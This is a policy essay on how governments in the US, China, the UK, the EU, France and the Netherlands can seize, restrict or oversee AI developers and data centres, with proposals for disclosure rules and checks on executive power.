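Davidson and Hadshar weighed these benefits in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and found several uncertain. China might respond by centralising its own research, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. A large project would also be bureaucratic, and pausing a project set up to beat China might be politically difficult.

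They were more confident that one project would concentrate power. No competitor would have both the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct, and it would have less reason to sell its best models. It would also work more closely with the White House than several companies could, because a president has limited time. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, an unfinished note, raises the possibility that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to succeed might become a de facto world government. They thought centralisation would probably do more harm than good, but were very uncertain. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that a single project may be the best option available, since separate developers may find it harder to agree on safety standards.

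Hastings-Woodhouse describes how to make the project safer, without taking a position on whether it should exist. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts, and the project would need the board's approval to train or deploy a major new model, with a supermajority required for the riskiest steps. One precedent she cites is the board that oversees safety at America's nuclear weapons facilities. It has up to five Senate-confirmed members, with no more than three from one party. A special inspector general would audit the work. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, and employees could raise concerns anonymously through a representative.

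These measures deal mainly with accidents. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe but stay out of decisions about its strategic use. It could therefore approve a reliable, obedient model that the president then used to plan the removal of his opponents. The design leaves this gap, but Hastings-Woodhouse says that concentration of power is outside the scope of her paper.

Forethought's safeguards address the gap more directly:

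- The government would prefer a partnership with companies to outright ownership, and several organisations could sell access to the models.
- Legislative committees and courts would oversee the project, ideally with allied countries.
- Formal rules would forbid use for the political gain of a person or party.
- Nobody inside the project could make major decisions alone, and members of all major parties would see what its models can do.
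- The armed forces would buy AI from several independent developers, and no one person could command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup.

Some of these would be hard to combine with a single project. If one project trains all the best models, different suppliers may all sell versions of the same system, with the same hidden faults. Legislators and judges would also need their own experts to know whether the project's staff were telling them the truth.

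Forethought also wants AI systems to follow the law, but someone has to decide what the law is during a constitutional crisis. If a model follows the president's lawyers' interpretation, the rule gives little protection against him. Davidson suggests the model could predict how the Supreme Court would rule in good faith. Filan worries about AI systems obeying the law too strictly, since perfect obedience would have prevented American independence. Davidson concedes that a government which automates its army will build in some answer to such questions, even if nobody has thought about them.

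The deeper problem with a single project is that its internal checks last only as long as those in charge respect them, whereas competitors have their own reasons to keep watching one another. Davidson told Filan that a very carefully designed single project could still improve on today's weak controls, but he would prefer several developers under strict regulation, because they could inspect each other's models for hidden loyalties. A military that bought from two of them could let one company's AI control a robot and give the other's the power to shut it down.

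## How other constitutions arm and restrain the executive

A Chinese, British or French leader could use loyal AI in the same ways as an American one, but under different laws. American emergency powers are spread across many narrow statutes, and lawyers dispute whether each one covers data centres. Some laws abroad easily cover them. Any restraint on the executive there comes from who has to approve an order, how soon it lapses and whether a judge can stop it.

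### China

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they learn of it secret. Article 17 lets intelligence officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and install their own equipment. They must return what they took, pay for its use and compensate for any damage. No court has to approve the request, and anyone who obstructs it risks up to 15 days' detention or prosecution.

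Article 17 clearly covers data centres, which are sites full of communications equipment. It is less certain that the law covers model weights, though the duty to "support" intelligence work is vague enough to include handing over a copy. Lawyers acting for Huawei told American regulators in 2018 that the law could not make a company build back doors into its products. They could point to the words "in accordance with law", which qualify the duty. A developer relying on those words would have to complain to the agency's superiors or find a court willing to define them.

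China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 is meant for war or a serious threat to the country's security or territory. The standing committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature, decides on mobilisation, and the president then issues the order. But if the threat is direct and immediate, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission may act before the committee decides, reporting to it at the same time. Once mobilisation begins, officials can requisition civilian materials and facilities and take control of whole industries, including telecommunications and information networks. Owners get their property back after use and are due compensation for direct losses.

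These checks are weaker in practice than on paper because the Communist Party leads the legislature and the courts as well as the government. Chinese law lets an owner sue over a requisition or the compensation for it, but it bars suits over "acts of state" in defence and foreign affairs, and officials would surely classify a wartime order as one.

The party can also influence companies outside an emergency. Company law requires firms to provide for party organisations, which the party's own rules call for wherever three or more members work. The party committee leads in a state-owned enterprise. In a private firm it has no legal power to overrule the board, but managers who are party members are subject to party discipline, which courts do not review.

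Special shares give the state a formal seat on a company's board. In 2021 a company backed by state investors bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. State investors later took similar stakes in units of Alibaba. ByteDance has said its arrangement exists to satisfy Chinese licensing rules for media and has no effect abroad. That director can't outvote the other two, but he sees the board's papers, and his colleagues know whom he represents. This resembles the US government's seat at US Steel, except that an American company can sue the government in a court the president does not control.

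### The United Kingdom

British ministers have a wider emergency power than any single statute gives an American president, but it expires much sooner. Under Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, the monarch, acting on ministers' advice, may make emergency regulations. A senior minister may make them alone if waiting might cause serious damage. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including requisitioning or confiscating property "with or without compensation". The minister must be satisfied that an emergency exists or is imminent, that the measure is necessary and proportionate, and that the need is urgent.

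Suppose AI agents in a British data centre are disabling hospitals, and a minister makes regulations to take over the site. The minister must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. If Parliament is away for more than five days, it must be recalled. The regulations lapse seven days after they are put before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even if approved, they lapse after 30 days. To keep the site for six months, the minister would need six or seven sets of regulations, each with a vote in both Houses.

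The time limit protects a building better than a model, because anything already done under the regulations stands when they lapse. If the minister had confiscated a copy of the weights in the first week, he could argue in the sixth week that the government still owned it. He could also make new regulations after losing a vote, though he would have to defend them before the same Parliament.

The courts are the other restraint. Regulations may not amend the Human Rights Act, and the minister must declare that they respect the rights it protects, including the right to property. A judge could therefore still rule against confiscation without compensation. Nobody has tested this, and even during the coronavirus pandemic ministers relied on public health law and a new Act instead of Part 2.

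UK ministers have used the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* in deals involving several chip firms. The power arises when someone gains control of a company or an asset, for instance by passing 25% of the shares. A minister can then "call in" the deal and, without a vote in Parliament, make a final order if the minister finds that the deal poses a risk to national security and that the order is necessary and proportionate. The order may require a sale, impose conditions, appoint someone to supervise the business or forbid people to disclose the order's contents. A breach can lead to up to five years in prison, or a penalty of up to £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher.

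The Act covers deals from November 2020 onwards, so the minister can undo some that were completed before its main provisions came into force. A holding company owned by Chinese funds bought 80.2% of FTDI, a chip designer registered in Glasgow, on 7 December 2021, four weeks before those provisions took effect. Officials noticed the purchase only in May 2023, and in November 2024 the minister ordered the buyer to sell.

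The buyer challenged the order in the High Court and lost (*FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, 2025). The judges saw secret evidence, and security-cleared lawyers argued for the buyer but could not tell it what they had read. Mr Justice Butcher accepted that conditions on FTDI's management would have reduced the risk, but he gave great weight to the minister's view that only a sale would reduce it enough. He also found that the order did not state proper reasons, as the Act requires, but upheld it because internal papers showed that the minister had reasons. An American company would have had a better chance of winning on the failure to state proper reasons, at least in the San Francisco court that ruled for Anthropic.

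A forced seller has no right to compensation for its full loss either. The investment group LetterOne, founded by Russian businessmen, had to sell the broadband company Upp and asked for compensation, which ministers refused. Paul, Weiss' *UK Court Rules No Right to Fair Value Compensation* explains that the Act allows the government to give financial help but doesn't require it. On 28 November 2025 the Court of Appeal held that the proceeds of the sale were sufficient compensation. A data centre owner forced to sell would likewise get only what a buyer would pay in a forced sale.

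Most interventions are gentler. In 2025 the government let an investor raise its stake in Agile Analog, a supplier to the microelectronics industry, on conditions that gave ministers a say over who sits on the board without buying any shares. The UK government's *Acquisition of an additional 48.9% shareholding in Agile Analog Limited* (2025) lists rules on the board's composition and decisions, security vetting for some directors, and advance notice of technology transfers to the investor.

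Ministers rarely use this power. In the year to March 2026 companies notified 1,324 deals, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), and ministers made nine final orders. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) counts 17 final orders the year before, and finds that three of the latest nine concerned data infrastructure. Proposed reforms would require companies to notify fewer AI deals and more data centre deals.

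The Act is of little use against a developer whose ownership is not changing. But it also covers changes of control over assets, including know-how, so a licence to use model weights might qualify. If it did, a minister could attach conditions to the licence even though nobody was buying the company.

### The European Union and France

The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so Article 2(3) of the AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. This removes a restraint on the executive but gives ministers no new power to command anyone. If a French intelligence service has a company build a surveillance model for its sole use, the Act's bans and safety duties do not apply, although human rights law does. If the police later use the same model on ordinary crime, the Act covers that use.

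The exclusion may be incomplete. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that Union privacy law still applied when governments ordered telecoms companies to keep customers' data for security reasons. A developer under a similar order could cite that case to argue that other Union laws still apply, but not the AI Act, because its exclusion is worded more broadly.

The European Commission has some direct power over AI developers. It may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, and may fine a provider that doesn't comply. The provider can contest this in the EU's courts. The power exists to enforce the EU's AI Act, so the Commission could not properly use it to make a model serve a government.

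The EU's emergency powers are weaker. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, was a response to the pandemic, when member states closed borders and hoarded masks. The Council of national ministers must first vote to activate an emergency. The Commission can then ask a company to prioritise orders for crisis-relevant goods, but the company may decline if it explains why. The law excludes semiconductors, which the EU's Chips Act covers, and computing time is not classed as a good, so the law gives the Commission little power over data centre owners.

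The owner has much more to fear from a national government. France rewrote its requisition law in 2023, and the Defence Code now allows the government to requisition any person, company, goods or services needed to meet a threat to activities essential to the nation's life, the population, its territory or its institutions. The government can do this by a decree adopted in the Council of Ministers, without a vote in Parliament, and the threat need only be foreseeable.

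This wording includes services such as computing time, which the older US plant-seizure laws do not clearly cover. The decree can also reach individuals, so France could order a data centre's engineers to keep working, whereas an American official who occupied the building might find that they had left.

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reviews such decrees and can hear an urgent claim about a fundamental freedom within 48 hours. The measures must be proportionate and end when they are no longer needed. France does not appear to have used the new law on an AI developer or a data centre.

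### The Dutch order at Nexperia

The clearest recent use of an emergency law on a European chip firm was in the Netherlands. Nexperia, a Nijmegen firm owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. On 30 September 2025 the economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before, according to Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025). The government alleged that the chief executive was trying to transfer the company's assets and technology to a foreign entity.

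The Dutch order against Nexperia was to last a year. Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025) reports that the company could not move operations, dismiss executives or take major strategic decisions without approval. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) states that the minister could block or reverse decisions that threatened the company's future in Europe. Ownership did not change and the factories kept running, but the minister had acted alone and the public did not learn of the order until 12 October. Nexperia could have gone to court, though Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) notes that a lawsuit would not have suspended the order.

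The Enterprise Chamber, a commercial court in Amsterdam, went further than the minister. At the request of members of Nexperia's board, it suspended the chief executive and placed all but one of Wingtech's shares under an administrator. The Dutch government has stressed that it had no part in this, and the court explained in Rechtspraak's *Ruling Nexperia Enterprise Chamber* that the minister's order played no role in its decision.

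China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, where the company packages most of its chips, and carmakers soon ran short. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, following talks with China, according to Evertiq's *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after talks with China* (2025). He arguably no longer needed the order, because the court had already suspended the man he distrusted. In February 2026 the court upheld the man's suspension and ordered an investigation of the company, according to Dutch News' *Court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia* (2026).

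The Dutch law would be harder to apply to an AI data centre. As its name indicates, it concerns goods, and a company that rents out computing time could argue that it doesn't supply any.

### The powers compared

| Law | Who must approve | What the executive can reach | Compensation | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, National Intelligence Law | Nobody outside the agencies | Help from any firm; sites, buildings, communications equipment | Fees for use, payment for damage | Until the task ends | Complaint to a superior agency; court review doubtful |
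| China, National Defence Mobilisation Law | Legislature's standing committee, but the executive may act first | Materials, facilities, control of whole industries | Direct losses | Until mobilisation ends | Courts may refuse the case as an act of state |
| UK, Civil Contingencies Act | Both Houses, within seven days | Almost anything, including confiscation | At the minister's choice, subject to human rights law | 30 days, repeatable | Ordinary courts |
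| UK, National Security and Investment Act | A minister alone | Forced sale, conditions or a supervisor after a change of control | Discretionary | As the order states | High Court, normally within 28 days |
| EU, AI Act | The Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | None specified | No fixed limit | EU courts |
| EU, Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | The Council | Priority for crisis-relevant goods, if the firm accepts | Payment for the goods | Six months, renewable | EU courts |
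| France, Defence Code | The Council of Ministers | People, companies, goods and services | Material, direct and certain losses | As long as the threat requires | Conseil d'État |

Britain's emergency law is the broadest of the seven and the only one whose use the legislature must approve within days. France gives its executive nearly as much power without a vote, and relies on judges to stop misuse. In China, the executive can seek approval from a body that the same party leads.

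### Who commands a foreign-owned data centre

Several governments can have some power over the same data centre. Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre outside Paris and runs an American developer's model there for a British bank. France controls the site, the power supply and the local staff, and its requisition law makes no exception for foreign owners. The United States can give orders to the company's headquarters and bar the developer from supplying the model, and Britain can regulate the bank.

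If France seized the site, it would gain the chips but perhaps not a working model. The company could hold the encryption keys in Seattle and cut off its remote administrators, and the US government could forbid the company to help France. France could still run an open model on the machines if its engineers could get past the owner's security. The United States could shut down the model within hours, but it could not use the chips itself while French police controlled the site.

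A British final order can govern conduct abroad by any company incorporated in the United Kingdom or doing business there. FTDI's managers worked in Singapore, and contractors in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States made its chips, but Britain could still force the sale because both FTDI and the holding company that owned it were British. In the Nexperia case, by contrast, a Dutch minister could overrule the head office in Nijmegen but had no way to make a factory in China ship its chips.

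Export rules reach further still, because they attach to the product. On the day Karremans acted, the US Commerce Department extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a firm on its blacklist. Wingtech was already on that list, so its Dutch subsidiary came under the restrictions too. Chips can carry similar conditions. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the United Arab Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to secure a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. The Emirati government will therefore not be fully free to decide who uses a campus on its own soil.

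Location protects the customers of a closed model even less. When Anthropic took Fable and Mythos offline in June, businesses that used them through large cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did. The order bound the developer, so it did not matter where the machines were or who owned them.

### When the producer cuts off a model

Most governments are in the position of those customers. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models. *Sovereign by necessity* calls the other countries dependent states and describes two losses they face. Their firms lose productivity, as companies did in June when work in progress stopped. The states also lose a tool for defending their networks, while attackers can still misuse closed models through ordinary commercial accounts or run models whose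 weights have been published. France's president said after the June order that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

China could do the same. Some states treat Chinese open models as insurance against US restrictions, but the Chinese government could withhold the next generation from other countries. Those states would keep any weights they had already downloaded but could lose access to updates.

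Almost none of these governments could build computing capacity to rival that of American companies. The United Kingdom has committed £2 billion to public computing, and its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts. Amazon's New Carlisle site draws roughly 200 times as much. Wealthier programmes have not achieved independence either. About 70% of the national projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

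A dependent state can afford to run an open model on its own machines. *Sovereign by necessity* puts the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars and advises governments to store the weights in their own country, because a foreign hosting service can shut down as easily as a closed model's website. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its open model Kimi K3. At $30,000 a chip, the chips for one copy would cost about $1.9 million, before power, networking and staff. A government would need many copies to serve its ministries.

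The substitute is good but weaker than the best closed models. In July, British and American government testers measured Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in a browser engine. It never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. This gap may hardly matter for sorting security alerts or reviewing code, but it matters a good deal for finding flaws before an enemy does. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference.

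A treaty could in theory close the gap by promising notice, published criteria and exemptions for allies. Satellite navigation suggests that governments would not fully trust it. Europe built Galileo at great expense because the United States, though an ally, could deny it GPS in a crisis. Assurances about AI would be harder to believe, since they would depend on private companies as well as a government.

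The danger may be smaller than it looked in June. Washington restored access within weeks, and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they would fight a long cut-off. Open models also spread however strict the controls are. But *Sovereign by necessity* argues that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works, and that even a failing control can lock a country out for months. Emil Michael's threat in October to use export controls on uncooperative developers supports the first point. The second point depends on how quickly open models keep catching up, which is uncertain.

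Buying national computing power can also weaken domestic checks on the executive. A minister who wants control of a private data centre needs a decree or emergency regulations, with whatever scrutiny those bring, but may need neither to redirect machines the state already owns. In Britain, the University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, so there is at least one institution between ministers and the machine.

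## Disclosure duties and official inspectors

A British minister who takes over a data centre under emergency regulations has to tell Parliament, because the regulations lapse within days unless both Houses approve them. American law has no such general rule. It attaches each disclosure duty to a particular legal power, so what an executive must reveal depends on which power it chooses to use.

### What the law makes officials reveal

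| Source of the duty | What officials must reveal, to whom and when | What they may keep back |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The declaration, at once, to Congress and in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette); a renewal notice each year; spending reports every six months | Orders made under the emergency can go to Congress in confidence |
| Federal Register Act (1935) | Proclamations, executive orders and rules of general application | Orders that bind only federal agencies; letters to one company; classified directives |
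| Defense Production Act (DPA) | Most large Title III funding, 30 days ahead, to Congress; an annual report to Congress from an interagency committee | Individual rated orders; information that companies supply in confidence |
| The two supply-chain-risk laws | Notice of each exclusion to congressional committees, with the reasons for rejecting milder measures | The notice may be classified, and nobody has to publish it |
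| Covert action law | The president's written finding, to the intelligence committees, before the action starts | In extraordinary circumstances, only eight congressional leaders need be told |
| AI use inventories | Civilian agencies' uses of AI, once a year, to the public | National security systems; individual uses by the Pentagon and intelligence agencies |

The National Emergencies Act is the strictest of these, but none of the actions against AI companies in 2026 relied on a declared emergency. The yearly renewal has also become routine. For more than 45 years, presidents of both parties have renewed the emergency over Iran that President Carter declared in 1979.

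The Federal Register Act works least well when an order targets one company. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic forced the company to withdraw a model that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people. The letter took effect without publication because its only addressee had received it. The Act arguably did not require publication of Executive Order 14409 either, since that order binds only federal agencies, though presidents publish numbered orders by custom.

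Export law also shields licence applications from public disclosure, but it does not let Commerce withhold them from Congress. The chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can demand them. The committee may not know, however, that there is anything to demand, because Commerce has no duty to report each is-informed letter. Similarly, nothing in Title I of the DPA requires officials to tell Congress that they have sent a rated order to a developer.

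The covert action law applies to attempts to influence conditions abroad when the government means to hide its role, so it would usually not cover a secret seizure at home, such as an order to a data centre in Ohio. If an intelligence agency were involved, a separate duty to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" would apply.

Telling a few legislators may not achieve much. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller received a briefing on the National Security Agency's secret surveillance programme, which the White House had disclosed to only a handful of members of Congress. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not evaluate it because the secrecy rules barred him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. A legislator told under similar rules that officials had ordered changes to a model's training would be in a worse position, since very few members could judge the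 change without technical help.

AI inventories record which AI systems an agency uses, but not what the agency has ordered a company to do. If Claude appeared in the Treasury's inventory one year but not the next, a careful reader might infer that something had happened, but only months later and without an explanation.

### What inspectors can demand

An inspector general audits and investigates a single agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress. The law entitles inspectors general to any record their agency holds, and they can subpoena documents from companies. The Pentagon's inspector general can also compel testimony from people outside the government. Commerce's inspector general could therefore ask for the evaluation that Jeffrey Kessler said justified the June letter. The Pentagon's could ask Hegseth what he and his deputy discussed about Nvidia.

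Inspectors general cannot reverse a decision or suspend an order. The defense secretary may block an inquiry that involves operational plans or intelligence, but Congress must be told within 30 days. The White House has no inspector general, so none could question the president about his calls to Nvidia's directors.

Audit results may stay secret too. In September 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) listed an audit of security controls on the Pentagon's regional clocks. Its website gave the title and a note that the report was classified and no redacted version was available. An audit of how the Pentagon runs AI on classified networks could well be listed the same way.

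The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. The GAO can demand agency records and examine a contractor's records about a federal contract. If an agency refuses, the GAO must wait 20 days, file a formal report and wait another 20 days before it can sue. The June export controls lasted 18 days, so they would have ended before the GAO could sue.

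The GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or his budget director can also block a suit over certain internal or law enforcement records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. In 2002 a judge dismissed the GAO's suit for the records of Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the agency had no standing. Congress confirmed the GAO's right to sue in 2017, but such lawsuits remain rare.

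### The removals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general. CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* puts the number at 17. The White House personnel office notified them in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", and their agencies cut off their access to buildings and networks. Trump gave neither the 30 days' notice to Congress nor the specific reason for each removal that the law required.

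Eight of them sued. Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025 that the president had broken the law, writing "That much is obvious," but she refused to reinstate them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, she reasoned that Trump could send the notice and lawfully remove them again after 30 days, so losing that month was not irreparable harm of the kind that justifies an injunction. This makes the notice rule hard to enforce, since a president who ignores it gets the removals he wanted a month sooner.

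Judge Reyes paused the rest of the case to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter, about the removal of a Federal Trade Commission member. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ruled for Trump on 29 June. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) summarises the holding as requiring that the president be able to remove his "subordinates". It also reports that the first district judge to consider job protections for lower-ranking officers after the decision upheld them. Inspectors general may count as lower-ranking because they answer to agency heads, and the notice requirement burdens the president less than a ban on removal would, since it only delays the removal. The government will probably still argue that the requirement is now invalid. In July 2026 Judge Reyes told both sides to prepare for motions that could decide the case without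 a trial.

Many inspector general posts stayed empty. Trump sent the Senate only nine nominees in 2025, according to *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, from CREW, an advocacy group critical of him. Government Executive (2026) reported in May that most of those confirmed had worked in one of his administrations, though his newer nominees generally had experience in an inspector general's office. The Pentagon again has a Senate-confirmed inspector general, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Press Releases*.

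Inspector general offices have also lost nearly 1,500 staff across the government since 2024, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*. The White House proposed cutting another 85 jobs at the Homeland Security office, whose inspector general had not posted either of his last two half-yearly reports, partly because of gaps in the department's funding. In March he wrote to warn congressional committees about the department's conduct, according to Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* (2026). *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages at several offices.

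In *Who watches the watchdogs?*, Newhouse (2026) reports that the administration put a hold on funding in 2025 for the council that coordinates inspectors general, and that the GAO found flaws in how the inspectors themselves are overseen. Former leaders of the council have since proposed reforms to protect its independence (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*). Lerner (2026), in *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs*, expects the debate over these reforms to reach a decisive point soon.

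The inspector general system still works in some cases, though. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* cites a report by the Pentagon's acting inspector general, a career official, that strongly criticized Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to share details of a military strike. The Labor Department's inspector general, a former Republican congressman whom Trump appointed, investigated the labor secretary, and two of her senior aides resigned. Both inquiries concerned an official's personal conduct, and it is less certain that the same offices would challenge a policy the president has publicly made his own. The Signal inquiry also took about eight months, long enough for an executive to make extensive use of a seized AI model.

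### How four actions came to light

Of the four actions below, the White House published a full legal text at the time for only one.

| Action | Who told the public first | Official record | How other details came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation of Anthropic | Trump and Hegseth, on social media, 27 February | Their posts that day; the formal letters, dated 3 March, went to Anthropic | Bloomberg Government obtained the notice to Congress by 5 March; the lawsuits exposed the reasoning |
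| Export letter | Anthropic, 12 June | No publication of the letter; the commerce secretary posted about the review on 30 June | Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter within days |
| June review order | The White House, 2 June | Full text online that day, then in the Federal Register | Law firms explained the changes from an earlier draft |
| Reported Nvidia discussions about the DPA | The Washington Post, 25 November | None; an unnamed Pentagon official denies that they took place | Other outlets relayed the Post's three unnamed sources |

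The designation looks like the second-best case, because officials announced it themselves in two posts. But Mortlock, Mosman and Levine point out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) that neither post cited any legal authority. That evening Anthropic said it had heard nothing directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the state of the talks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026).

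Hegseth's post was also misleading, because it went much further than the formal letters. Contractors learned this from Anthropic, which described the letter's "narrow scope", and from law firms such as Mayer Brown (2026). A contractor who relied only on what officials had published would have cut far more ties than the law required.

*Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sent its notice to the leaders of both chambers of Congress and to several committees, asserting that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". When the article appeared on 5 March, Washington time, other agencies had already been dropping Claude for six days in response to the president's post, which triggered no duty to notify anyone.

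The export letter would have been much easier to miss if it had not switched off a popular product. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in the letter, according to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, and Commerce declined to comment. Even the letter that ended the controls became known because Reuters saw it. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, that letter recorded Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models. In his public post, quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick mentioned analysing and approving Fable but did not list these commitments, so someone who read only the post would not have learned that the government had won a lasting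 say in how Anthropic releases its models.

The review order eventually went through the normal process. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May, and Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June, with the review window cut from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The text went online the same day, according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). That source is a Substack newsletter, which is weak evidence for a date, but King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) analysed the order on 3 June, before it had a number. Publication let developers and rivals see what officials were asking for in the order, but not later requests to particular companies, such as the one that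 led OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6.

The Nvidia discussions left the least evidence. The Daily Beast's *Leak Reveals Pentagon Pete’s Wild Plan to Reinstate Sex-Mad CEO* dates the Post's report to Wednesday 25 November, two days after Huang's return. The Free Press Journal reports that by then Nvidia had acknowledged "input from senior levels of the U.S. government", without mentioning the DPA. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* reports that the White House referred the Post's questions about the strategy to the Pentagon. No disclosure law applied if officials only discussed a threat and never made it, or if someone passed it on to a director by telephone.

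Congress's inquiry into Huang's return began in private. Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says* says that only the chairs and senior minority members of two House committees could attend his interviews. The leaders of the House Intelligence Committee had expected to join but were excluded, and its senior Democrat, Jim Himes, warned that this might delay getting at the truth. Meanwhile the public heard, again from unnamed officials, that Trump was privately considering a government stake in Nvidia and had not yet raised it with the company. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* attributes this report to Semafor.

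### Proposals to close the gaps

The most useful change would be to require officials to notify Congress promptly whenever they issue a compulsory order to an AI developer or its computing suppliers, whichever law they use. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 already gives presidents 48 hours to report sending troops into hostilities, and they can put sensitive facts in a classified annex. With the same deadline, Congress would have had the reasons for the export letter by 14 June. Instead, four House members wrote to Commerce on 18 June to ask for them.

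The notice should go to whole committees and their cleared staff, to avoid Rockefeller's problem. It should also state the legal authority, what the company must do, and when the order ends. This would add little work for Commerce. An official who gives an is-informed notice by telephone must confirm it in writing within two working days, so the company already has most of this information.

Such a law would cover the export letter and the designation, but it would still miss informal pressure such as the Nvidia calls and the request to OpenAI. Extending it to every conversation between officials and AI companies would give Congress too many reports to review and might discourage useful cooperation on safety. A workable compromise is to include any request to withhold a model, alter its behaviour or replace a company's leadership. Officials could still evade the duty by hinting, but they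 would have to make sure nobody wrote the hint down.

A public register would inform people who don't receive notices to Congress, such as customers, competitors and foreign governments. Britain's National Security and Investment Act similarly requires ministers to publish a notice of each final order but lets them leave out sensitive details. An American register could list ordinary orders within days and hold back secret entries for a fixed period, after which an official would have to justify each further delay in writing. Without that requirement, secret entries would probably stay secret. The length of the delay matters more for AI than for most technologies because a frontier model can be obsolete within a year, so an entry released after five years would be mainly of historical interest.

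Automatic expiry would make officials restate their reasons each time they renewed an order. A 14-day limit would have forced Lutnick to renew the June controls once, on 26 June, the day he relaxed them. A 30-day limit would have changed nothing. But expiry does little if the same official can renew the order alone. The energy secretary has kept the Campbell coal plant open through seven successive 90-day orders, and the yearly renewals under the National Emergencies Act are no greater obstacle. A second order should therefore require approval from a court or Congress.

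Publishing rules on the government's own use of AI is the easiest of these proposals to adopt and the easiest to undo. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which has been public for years, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without revealing how any weapon works. Published rules also give inspectors a standard for judging conduct. If the only standard is "any lawful use", an inspector general who finds a model ranking the president's critics must prove that someone broke the law. Under a published ban on using AI for a party's political gain, which Forethought recommends, that use would clearly violate the rules. But an executive can rewrite its own directive overnight, so the ban would need to be in a statute.

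Officials who oppose disclosure argue that it tips off adversaries. A notice that Fable's safeguards had failed could have prompted attackers to look for the flaw before Anthropic fixed it. China might infer from an entry showing that the Pentagon had reserved 60,000 chips for a month that an operation was near. These risks are real, and they are greatest when the order has no effect that outsiders can see.

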